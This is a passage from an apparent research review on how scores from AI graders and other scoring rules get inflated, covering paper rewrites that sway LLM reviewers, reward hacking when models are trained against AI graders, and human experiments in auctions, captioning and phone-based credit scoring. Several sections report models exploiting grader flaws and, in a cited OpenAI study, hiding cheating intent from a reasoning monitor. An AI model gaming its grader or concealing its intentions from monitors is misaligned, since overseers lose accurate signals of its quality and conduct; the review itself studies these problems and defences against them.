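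The combined rewrite gained 0.09 points with GPT-5.5 as the grader and 0.03 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 with three smaller models. This suggests that more capable graders are harder to influence with a single rewrite. But when Opus 4.8 rewrote the submissions twice, with a review in between, the gains were 0.43 with GPT-5.5 and 0.26 with Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the two graders that rewarded redundant qualifications.

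That result seems to conflict with the penalty for cautious claims of novelty, probably because the graders had different tasks. Liao and colleagues' graders scored single paragraphs and checked whether the claims matched the evidence in them, while Li and colleagues' graders assessed whole papers, where novelty counts for more. An author might do best to claim novelty boldly but describe results cautiously.

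It is less clear whether weaker papers gain more. In the abstract experiment, the attack succeeded on more than half of the papers the grader had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Sorting papers by the grader's own first rating exaggerates this difference, because an unluckily low rating tends to rise on the next reading anyway. This effect appears in Li and colleagues' data, where very low first ratings generally rose even after rewrites meant to weaken the papers.

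*Review Arcade* avoids this problem by comparing papers that human reviewers had accepted with papers they had rejected. Scores rose for 42% of the rejected papers and fell for 19%, while 33% of the accepted papers gained and 24% lost. However, Li and colleagues found no consistent trend when they sorted papers by human ratings. It is safest to assume that score inflation is mostly unrelated to quality but may favour weaker work.

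On 64 past ICLR papers, ratings from Yang and colleagues' graders correlated at about 0.6 with the average human rating and had a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points. The table gives a rough estimate of how much that correlation would fall if inflation were unrelated to the human ratings.

| Who inflates | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or everyone by the same amount | 0.60 |
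| Half the authors, by 0.45 points (one rewrite) | 0.59 |
| Half the authors, by 1.21 points (repeated revision) | 0.53 |
| Everyone optimizes the abstract, and 38% gain 1.31 points | 0.52 |

So the grader would still be somewhat informative overall, but individual papers near a cutoff would fare much worse. On those 64 papers, two of the three graders rated accepted papers 0.94 points higher than rejected ones on average. Repeated revision raised scores from the same two graders by 1.47 and 1.24 points, more than that gap.

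The spread between submitters may narrow as AI writing becomes more common. In the experiment on abstracts, rewriting succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones, perhaps because AI-written papers already had the style that the graders scored highly. Some spread would remain, because gains vary from paper to paper even when everyone uses the same tool.

### Defences that leave the grader in place

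The easiest defence to try is a stricter prompt. Li and colleagues told their graders to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average ratings fell by 1.36 points, but the gap between favourable and unfavourable rewrites was 0.34 points, compared with 0.27 under the standard prompt. An evaluator who kept the old cutoff would therefore reject more papers, including good ones, without being better protected against favourable rewrites.

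Using several graders helps a little. Yang and colleagues' transfer results imply that an author who optimizes against one of three graders would gain about 1.06 points on the average of all three, compared with 1.42 on that grader alone. An author who optimized against all three would presumably gain more. Averaging also improves accuracy, but only slightly. In Baumann and colleagues' data, AI ratings correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human ratings. Averaging two such graders would raise the correlation with human ratings to about 0.17, and averaging any number of them could not raise it above 0.21.

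Collecting more reviews from the same grader does not protect against optimized submissions. Averaging removes random noise, but scores in the experiment on abstracts still rose when averaged over eight reviews. Optimized papers also tended to get more consistent ratings, which could make an editor trust those ratings more.

An evaluator can also mask style by having a language model paraphrase every submission before grading it. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that this partly undoes the effect of optimized wording. However, the paraphrasing model may change what the author claims. In Liao and colleagues' tests, models asked only to polish a paragraph still weakened or narrowed 3 to 11% of the authors' claims. Paraphrasing also hides real differences in clarity, and it is likely to preserve the framing of a paper's novelty and evidence, which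 affected ratings more than vocabulary did.

Deleting unsupported qualifications before grading would remove one known source of inflation, but also some useful cautions. Both of Liao and colleagues' annotators judged that the full paper warranted 16 of the 60 qualifications they examined.

Kaneko suggests a way to detect manipulation instead of preventing it. AI reviews of optimized papers were less predictable to a language model than reviews of the originals. An evaluator could use this difference to choose papers for a closer human check, but would first have to find out how often reviews of unmanipulated papers are similarly unpredictable.

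Where a reference exists, changing the question the grader answers has had a larger effect than any of these. Xu and colleagues' statement-checking method eliminated the significant gains from rewriting, but it agreed less with human ratings.

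## Experiments that train or search against an AI grader

An author who revises a paper with an AI grader might see a few dozen scores. A training run can have the grader score tens of thousands of a model's answers and adjust the model after every batch. Among that many answers, some can happen to exploit a flaw in the grader that an author would need luck or insight to find, and training then makes the model more likely to produce similar answers.

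### How training finds a grader's errors

In each training step, the model writes several answers to every question in a batch, and the grader scores them. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. A simpler method, best-of-N search, generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model.

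*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the grader's score as

J = r + B + ε

where *r* is true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. The noise mostly averages out over thousands of answers. The bias doesn't, and training rewards a point of bias exactly as much as a point of quality.

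A phrase that the grader overrates can be rare early in training and still end up in almost every answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that one answer in a thousand contains such a phrase and each training step raises its odds by 7%. The phrase appears in 3% of answers after 50 steps, 46% after 100 and 96% after 150. But if it starts in one answer in a million and the model writes 250 answers per step, it will appear about once in 4,000 steps, so it will probably never come up during training.

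Something similar happened by accident in *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026). Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one set of questions with GPT-4o as the grader. Around step 400, its graded accuracy on a different set jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers the grader marked correct contained the reference answer. The model had started to use headings, bullet points and bold text, and the grader accepted these answers. No other model or reward mix in the project showed anything similar.

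A grader's flaws matter only if the model in training happens to trigger them often enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this to predict reward hacking before training starts. It combines how often a model produces a trick with how often the grader wrongly rewards it. If a trick makes up 4% of a model's answers and fools the grader 10% of the time, it earns about one undeserved reward per step, or 300 over a run of 300 steps. A model exploited a deliberately flawed grader at roughly that total. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders in training, describes an experiment with eight planted biases. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

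### Why more training can make a model worse

The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimized answers against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N search, the true reward followed

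R = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary output, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors cancel it. The peak is at *d* = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward is highest when the search picks the best of about 150 answers, and a more thorough search makes things worse. Larger reward models suffered less from this. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early.

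*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained models on mathematics problems with known answers but took the reward from an AI grader. The reward kept rising, while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, in which an opponent can point out errors before the grader decides, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate recovered about 45% of the difference in peak accuracy between training on the grader's verdicts without debate and training on the correct answers.

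Many developers now train on rubrics, which list the points a good answer should make. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On ordinary answers, the weak grader agreed with a panel of leading models on 76–82% of criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92%. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

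*Checking the Checkers* also reports the share of newly credited criteria, those the grader said a model had newly satisfied, that the panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. Before training, only about 10% of the weak grader's verdicts had wrongly credited a criterion. That figure covers all criteria, not just new credits, so the comparison is rough, but an evaluator who relied on the 10% figure would have been far too optimistic.

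A strong grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. On 78.4% of prompts, AI judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong grader. These judges have their own biases, but those are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

Optimizing against an AI grader doesn't always do this much damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, a task where a program can compute exactly how good each explanation is. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731.

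| Reward used in training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact check of the explanation | 0.871 |
| AI grader | 0.865 |
| Check that the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 |

The AI grader was nearly as good as the exact check. The third reward measures something real, but it failed because it doesn't account for whether each cited feature is necessary. In one example, the trained model cited eight features when only three mattered. The flawed check gave the final model a score of 0.940.

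Grading errors also differ in how far they spread. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) used 814 training runs to teach models either to answer factual questions from memory or to decline. When a grader accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that one question. Wrong rejections did more harm because they also affected new questions. One grader rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. Changing another grader's verdicts on those twelve by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

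These results are consistent with each other if grader errors matter when they reward something the model can reuse on many questions, such as bold headings or a refusal, and not when they reward a wrong fact that helps on only one.

### When the grader only has the answer to go on

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a model that grades its own answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made it prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Zhou turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning when it wrote answers, which kept its accuracy low.

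After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou measured accuracy with the paper's *hidden anchor*, a comparison with correct answers that never enters the grader's prompt or the training. When Zhou used the correct answers as the reward instead, the grader's acceptance rate didn't drift away from true accuracy, so the training method itself didn't cause the drift.

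If *A* is accuracy, *F* is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and *M* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

(1 − A)F − AM

The gap between the grader's score and the model's true accuracy *A* can't exceed 1 − *A*. The grader can overrate a model that is right 90% of the time by at most 10 percentage points, but it can overrate one that is right 20% of the time by up to 80. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model can barely do, which are also the tasks where a developer most wants it to improve.

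Using other graders helped less than one might hope. The table shows the share of the model's wrong answers that each grader accepted in one run, before and after the first round of training.

| Grader | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

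The model was trained only on its own verdicts, but graders from other companies also accepted its new errors. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three graders accepted, the model learned to satisfy all three, which jointly accepted 73% of its wrong answers. A larger grader not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both model and grader, scores became inflated in three of five runs, so inflation isn't inevitable.

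Search alone can have the same effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and select the one it judged best. Of the selected programs, 29% passed hidden tests, compared with 27% for a single attempt. But the gap between the grader's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. In terms of the earlier calculation about applicants who write many drafts, nearly all of the gain in acceptance came from the grader's errors.

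Stronger graders make errors harder to find, but they also make the truth harder to check. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained against graders that reason before deciding also learned to fool the more capable AI judge that the researchers used as ground truth. Zhou's comparison with known answers avoids this problem.

### Making the grader solve the task first

Zhou first told the grader to recompute the answer and to reject the model's answer when uncertain, but the grader still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then made the grader write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The grader then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the model's answer throughout. Zhou's explanation is that a grader that starts from someone else's answer tends to find reasons to accept it.

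A stricter version hides the model's answer until the grader has finished. When Zhou used this version as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The model was no longer rewarded for convincing errors, but its accuracy in mathematics barely improved.

Having a grader solve each problem first works less well when its own answers are often wrong. A grader that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate is at most its own error rate. Zhou's grader could reason step by step and solved 93% of the problems, so it was almost an answer key. In the coding experiment, committing to a solution first reduced the gap for a larger grader from 38 to 23 points but slightly widened it for the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

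*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined whether popular software uses this defence. None of the 24 relevant grader configurations in eight evaluation frameworks did. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the submitted answer already in view, which is close to the instruction that had failed in Zhou's test. The instruction in all nine came from the same prompt and included the same typing error.

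Gozel then ran a search on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and the two best in each round served as examples for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which graded the programs with one of the standard configurations. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct. The search found no errors to exploit on two of the tasks, because Sonnet solved them from the start. The table gives results from two runs on each of the other two tasks.

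| | Merging time intervals | Reading durations |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring but wrong programs, standard grader (of 96) | 90 and 93 | 37 and 41 |
| The same, when the grader commits first | 0 and 0 | 50 and 75 |
| Grader's own success in a separate test | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the first task, the winning program joined intervals that didn't touch, so that 1–2 and 3–4 became 1–4. Opus identified the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having Opus commit to its own solution before grading eliminated this error because that solution was correct. In the second task, Opus's solution wrongly accepted some badly written durations. In one run, the programs ended with exactly the same hidden-test score as Opus's solution, while the search reported a score of 0.99.

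Two tasks are too few to estimate how often the defence backfires, and its success on the first may be partly luck, since Opus solved that task only once in three attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times. As a standard grader, Haiku gave high scores to only 4 wrong programs out of 96. Evaluators should therefore test whether a grader can do the specific task, whatever its general reputation. Gozel's test took twelve questions per grader and cost at most 15 pence.

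The defence also needs a correct answer that the grader can compare with the submission, which grant proposals and essays don't have. Zhou suggests that a grader could instead commit to a rubric in advance. That might stop the submission from shaping the standard, but the grader could still misjudge whether the submission meets it.

### What the grader needs to see

A grader may be unable to solve a task only because it lacks the necessary material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages didn't give a cost. A grader given only this careful-looking answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it found that one of them included a price range.

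Kumar and colleagues varied what graders saw on seven datasets. On one collection of factual claims, three graders that differed at least tenfold in price scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, when guessing would score 0.5. With the source, all three scored between 0.775 and 0.795. In another test, a grader given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with the full text.

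A reference answer was a less reliable substitute. It helped with questions that have one right answer. But on news summaries, giving the grader the article improved precision, and adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, apparently because the grader treated one acceptable summary as the standard for all of them. The methods described earlier that score a text against a reference may have the same problem, although they measure more narrowly what the texts have in common.

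The most worrying results come from experiments in which a model revises its answers using the grader's comments. In one experiment, a model's initial answers met 84% of 1,664 simple requirements that a program could check, such as length limits. The model then revised its answers after receiving one of several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| From a grader that saw only the answer | 70% |
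| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a grader that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A correct list of the failures | 90% |

With the uninformed grader's feedback, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken without feedback. On a smaller sample, the uninformed feedback did more damage in each of three rounds, and the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%. The experiment involved no training, so the harm came from the model following bad feedback, not from reward hacking.

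Hiding the entire task from the grader is an extreme case, but hiding only the requirements in the user's request still caused a drop of 8 percentage points. The same omission could easily happen if a developer put the requirements in a system prompt that the grader didn't receive.

The results for other tasks are less clear. On arithmetic, a bare instruction to revise was the worst option, reducing correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while uninformed feedback reduced them to 85%. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions beforehand and tested 81, of which only 32 met the standard they had set. Their measurements are therefore more useful than the general theory they drew from cybernetics, the study of control systems.

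### Penalties that move the problem

Developers often penalise known tricks, and *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) shows how this can fail. The models in this study answered questions using retrieved documents. Nagori trained them on low-compute, word-based approximations of what AI graders look for, including overlap between the answer and the documents, rather than on an AI grader's scores.

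The models learned to copy text. On a set of questions about medical research, they gave the correct answer 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the untrained model. These figures count only answers that a model states itself, so a long quotation with no conclusion counts as wrong. When a model stated its answer before copying, the response still contained that answer. Repeating the question also raised the reward but did not reduce accuracy.

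A standard faithfulness grader would rate the copied text highly, since a quotation never contradicts its source. The grader also returned no score for 28–41% of answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the untrained model. A developer who looked only at the average score could miss both the copying and the missing scores.

Nagori then tested a penalty for bad formatting, a common defence against gaming. In six matched sets of runs, the copying rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 when the system cleaned up the answers without penalizing them. Copying may have been the easiest way to keep the reward for overlap without triggering the penalty.

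Giving no credit for a shortcut seems to work better. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a training method that gives credit only for sentences that the model writes itself. Models trained this way showed no significant increase in copying, empty statements or refusals in any of 20 settings, whereas other training methods showed such shortcuts in 55 of 60 comparisons. The models could have evaded the rule by changing a few words in each copied sentence, but they wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 settings.

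Penalties are especially risky when they apply to the evidence developers use to detect reward hacking. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on coding tasks while a second model checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and still cheated at a substantial rate. They recommend against strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

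The earlier discussion of audits led to a similar prediction, that a fine for one trick encourages submitters to switch to tricks that auditors can't recognise. Here, the model didn't need a new trick, because it could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the old one. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This decline is reassuring to the extent that the test can detect cheating that a model doesn't mention.

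Developers can instead use detection to decide which training runs to stop or discard, without feeding it into the reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which an AI auditor that couldn't see the grader flagged all six runs where models had exploited the grader. A developer would also need to know how often the auditor flags runs without exploitation. Repeatedly discarding runs until one passes still selects for models that fool the auditor, though with far fewer attempts than training against the auditor would allow.

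### How much of the theory applies to a model in training

Che's reason for undervaluing quality, which was to reduce the profits of efficient firms, doesn't apply to a model in training. A firm in an auction weighs the profit from a higher score against the cost of achieving it, but a model in training has no private cost in this sense. It doesn't bid, can't decline to take part and keeps no profit.

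In training, the nearest equivalent of an inflation cost is how rarely the untrained model produces a trick. In the models from earlier sections, each further point of inflation costs a firm more than the last, so the firm eventually stops inflating. But in training, a trick gets easier to repeat as it becomes more common, which is why graded accuracy can stay at 5% for hundreds of steps and then jump to 95%.

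The advice to optimize less against a manipulable score still applies. The model trained with a weak rubric grader would have been better if training had stopped at step 200. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, acting on only the most serious of the uninformed grader's complaints, instead of all of them, reduced the loss from 10 percentage points to 4.

The reason is different, though. Frankel and Kartik's evaluator wants to learn which submitters are good, so uneven inflation is harmful in itself. A developer wants to make one model better and can tolerate a lot of inflation if quality rises too. Suppose that quality and bias both follow normal distributions across the untrained model's answers, and that training maximises *w* times the average score minus a standard penalty for moving away from the original model. Average quality then changes by

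w(σ² + c)

where σ² is the variance of quality and *c* is its covariance with bias. If quality and bias are unrelated, *c* is zero and more pressure always improves the model, however inflated its score becomes. If the biases favour bad answers strongly enough, so that *c* is below −σ², any pressure makes the model worse.

Neither case would produce the pattern seen in most of these experiments, where quality rose and then fell. The relationship between quality and bias must therefore change during training, probably because the model runs out of improvements it can make while tricks can still raise its score. The right amount of pressure depends on when that happens. A developer can't tell this from the grader's score and needs a separate measure of quality, such as Zhou's hidden anchor.

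The prediction about omitted dimensions carries over almost unchanged. Truong and colleagues' developer neglected tasks outside the test, and the rubric-trained models likewise got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. A grader doesn't have to see every requirement to help. When Kumar and colleagues showed the grader none of the requirements, its feedback lowered the share of them that the model met by 12 percentage points. When they showed it 63% of the requirements, its feedback raised that share by 4.2 points, and showing it all of them increased the gain only to 4.8.

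Commitment matters much less in training, because ordinary training responds to scores the grader has already given, not to expectations about the rule. A developer can train a model on one measure and judge the result by another without announcing either. This advantage weakens if the developer uses the second measure to choose among many training runs, because that measure's errors will then partly determine which model is selected, a problem similar to the one Blum and Hardt studied in leaderboards.

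## Experiments with people who know how they are scored

People, unlike a model in training, can read a rule and change their behaviour before anyone scores them. The theory assumes that they know what raises the score, weigh the gain against the effort and make no mistakes. Three experiments test parts of this assumption, and people fall short of it in a different way in each.

### Bidding mistakes in a scoring auction

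Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, in *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, had 90 students in Rome bid in groups of five. In each of 11 auctions, every student received a quality *q* between 0 and 1 and chose only a discount *r* from a maximum price of 1. Delivering the contract cost ¼ + ¾*q*². The highest score won, where

S = (1 − w)q + wr

The weight on the discount, *w*, was 1/3 for half of the groups and 2/3 for the rest. In equilibrium, the bidder with the highest pseudo-value wins every auction under either rule. In the experiment, that bidder often lost, although the students offered larger discounts when the discount counted for more, as the theory predicts.

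| | Quality-heavy rule (*w* = 1/3) | Price-heavy rule (*w* = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pseudo-value wins | 95% | 43% |
| Second-highest wins | 5% | 42% |
| Third- or fourth-highest wins | 0% | 14% |
| Range of possible pseudo-values | 0.25 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Effect on the score of a 0.1 mistake in the discount | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Bids were closer to equilibrium under the price-heavy rule, even though it picked the right winner less than half as often. The last row of the table suggests that the students bid more carefully under this rule because the same mistake moved the score twice as far, making it more likely to lose them the contract or reduce their profit.

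The pseudo-values explain why the extra care didn't help. Under the quality-heavy rule, higher quality always means a higher pseudo-value, and the bidders' pseudo-values are well spread out. Under the price-heavy rule, the pseudo-value peaks at a quality of about 1/3, because anything higher costs more than it earns in points. Bidders with qualities of 0.3 and 0.4 then have pseudo-values of 0.555 and 0.553, so almost any mistake can reverse their order. Albano and colleagues estimate that switching to the price-heavy rule would have cut the chance of an efficient outcome by 71 percentage points if the mistakes had stayed the same. Smaller mistakes offset about 20 points of that drop, although this estimate is uncertain (p = 0.096).

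The gap between 95% and 43% exaggerates the difference between the two rules for two reasons. First, some wrong winners lose the buyer almost nothing, such as a bidder with a pseudo-value of 0.553 who beats one with 0.555. Second, the experiment barred discounts below zero and loss-making offers, so under the quality-heavy rule a student with a quality of 1 had only one permitted offer, and nobody with a lower quality could beat it. If the qualities within a group were independent, these limits alone would have guaranteed the right winner in more than half of the quality-heavy auctions. They guaranteed practically nothing under the price-heavy rule.

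The main limit is that the students couldn't choose their quality, so the experiment didn't test Che's prediction that firms set quality without regard to the competition. The students also saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

Bidders' mistakes do much the same damage as the grading errors in Sano and Tsuruoka's model, and both matter most when a rule puts submitters close together. An evaluator could therefore calculate how far apart typical submitters would be before choosing weights.

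### Writing for an AI or a human judge

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half the workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and told the rest that a graduate would. Neither group knew about the other. Both groups saw the same three criteria: interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph, so the workers had no reason to care whether their judge was strict or lenient.

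Afterwards, GPT-4o and three graduate students each scored every caption out of 9.

| | Told a human would judge | Told an AI would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average score from GPT-4o | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average score from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The workers who expected an AI judge wrote 0.28 standard deviations more. GPT-4o gave their captions lower scores anyway, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones.

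After adjusting for length, both the graduate students and GPT-4o rated the AI-judged group's captions lower. An extra 100 characters raised the students' ratings by about 1 point and GPT-4o's by about half a point. The AI-judged group's captions were 22 characters longer, so they should have scored about 0.22 points higher with the students and 0.11 higher with GPT-4o. They fell short of that by roughly 0.12 points with the students and 0.38 with GPT-4o. Across several ways of grading, Almog and colleagues estimate that quality at a given length dropped by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

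Whether that counts as worse work depends on why longer captions score higher. If they contain more useful detail, length is part of quality, and adjusting for it removes a real benefit of AI judging. Without the adjustment, the graduate students rated the captions written for an AI slightly higher. GPT-4o's scores are stronger evidence of a decline because they were lower even without the adjustment.

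Outside tools don't explain the decline. Almog and colleagues used pasted text as their main sign of outside help, and the graduate students gave pasted captions higher scores. The AI-judged group pasted more, which should have improved its work and does seem to account for its small lead with the human graders. GPT-4o rated the captions written for a human judge higher, both among those with pasted text and among those without.

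The doubling in pasting is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.0001) suggests. That value appears to treat every caption as independent, but 26 of the 208 workers pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions and produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. The difference between the groups amounts to about ten people's work.

Fear of a penalty and pride are two possible reasons why the judge's identity matters even when the money is the same. Both would make a person less willing to take shortcuts for a human reader than for a machine. On fear, Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, in which people assessing applications for a non-profit organisation marked down cover letters that looked like ChatGPT's work, although nobody had told them to. On pride, workers with a human judge said that a high score would please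 them more than workers with a machine judge did (4.41 out of 5 compared with 4.09).

People are also reluctant to admit using AI. Only 13 workers said they had used a tool like ChatGPT, but 29 predicted that detection software would flag at least one of their captions as AI-written when Almog and colleagues offered them $1 for a correct prediction.

AI judging may save enough money to justify a modest decline in quality. Grading everything with GPT-4o cost $11.67, not counting a day of programming, while the three graduate students cost $6,480. The experiment's main limitation is that it was a single session with a 2024 model. The workers received no scores during the session, so they couldn't learn what the AI rewarded.

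### Measuring the cost of inflation in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, come closest to measuring the cost of inflating a score, which the theory takes as given. They studied scores based on phone use. Lenders in Kenya use such scores to decide who gets a small loan, so borrowers have good reason to game them. In one case the paper cites, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

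The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how 1,557 Kenyans used their phones and paid them each week according to a rule. In the first stage, a typical rule rewarded one behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random.

Their model is the one used earlier for bidders who inflate. Changing a behaviour by *i* actions a week costs a person *ci*²/2, so a reward of β per action leads to a change of β/*c*. Texting was very easy to change, with a *c* of 0.035. At a cent per action, the model predicts about 29 extra texts a week, compared with two extra calls. Behaviours that depend on other people or on long-run habits were harder to change. The estimated *c* for the average length of a call, in seconds, was about 3 million.

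The evidence that people responded to rewards overall is very strong, but individual estimates are rough. The direct estimate for texts was 24.5 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. The model also leaves out side effects. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls made them send more texts, possibly to ask friends to call them.

In the second stage, the rules tried to guess something about the person, and the app offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses that you are a high-income earner". Changing one's phone use doesn't change one's income, so any response was pure inflation. The researchers compared an ordinary statistical rule, fitted to how people used their phones without incentives, with a robust rule that took the estimated costs into account. These are the two rules for income:

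| Weekly behaviour | Cost *c* | Ordinary rule (cents per action) | Robust rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and the weight on calls by only 13%. It applies the flattening that Frankel and Kartik recommend, with larger cuts for behaviours that people can change more easily.

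### What happened when the rule was public

Some participants saw only the reward, while others also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error across all the characteristics the rules were designed to estimate. The error is the gap between what a person earned under the rule and what they should have earned given their true characteristics.

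| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Tested with the rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Predicted with the rule public | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Tested with the rule public | $4.64 | $4.13 |

If nobody games the score, the robust rule is about 8 cents less accurate than the ordinary rule. When the rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower. When they were hidden, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the income rule alone, it was too small even when the rule was public.

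Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule raised its error by about 11%. Training a rule to expect gaming therefore roughly halved the increase in error from publishing it. Björkegren and colleagues give the robust rule's increase as 9.3%, but that figure compares the public robust rule with the hidden ordinary one.

These figures come from an experiment that presented its scoring rules in an unusually helpful way. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in their appendix that people in focus groups struggled with decimals, so the app expressed rules in phrases such as "minus 1 Ksh. for every 10 texts you send". Every rule used at most three behaviours. A funder that published a long formula without a calculator might see less gaming, or see it only from applicants who could work the formula out.

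Participants who could not see the formula were bad at guessing what the algorithm rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when participants could see the formula. Without it, people asked to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though neither change was statistically clear. This is some support for hiding a rule, at least from people who get no feedback. It may not apply to applicants who can repeatedly query a similar AI grader.

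The experiment's main limit is that phone use predicted very little to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test results. Across all the characteristics, it would have to explain roughly a fifth of the variation for even the public robust rule to be more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. The result is good evidence that anticipating gaming reduces the damage, but not that a weak score is worth using once people know the formula.

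A 2023 draft of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, used the estimated costs to simulate two common alternatives to the robust rule. Refitting the ordinary rule after each round of gaming nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, but accuracy then fell again, and for intelligence it ended lower than it started. Dropping every easily changed behaviour also did worse than the robust rule, because some of those behaviours carried useful information.

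### Ability, knowledge and willingness

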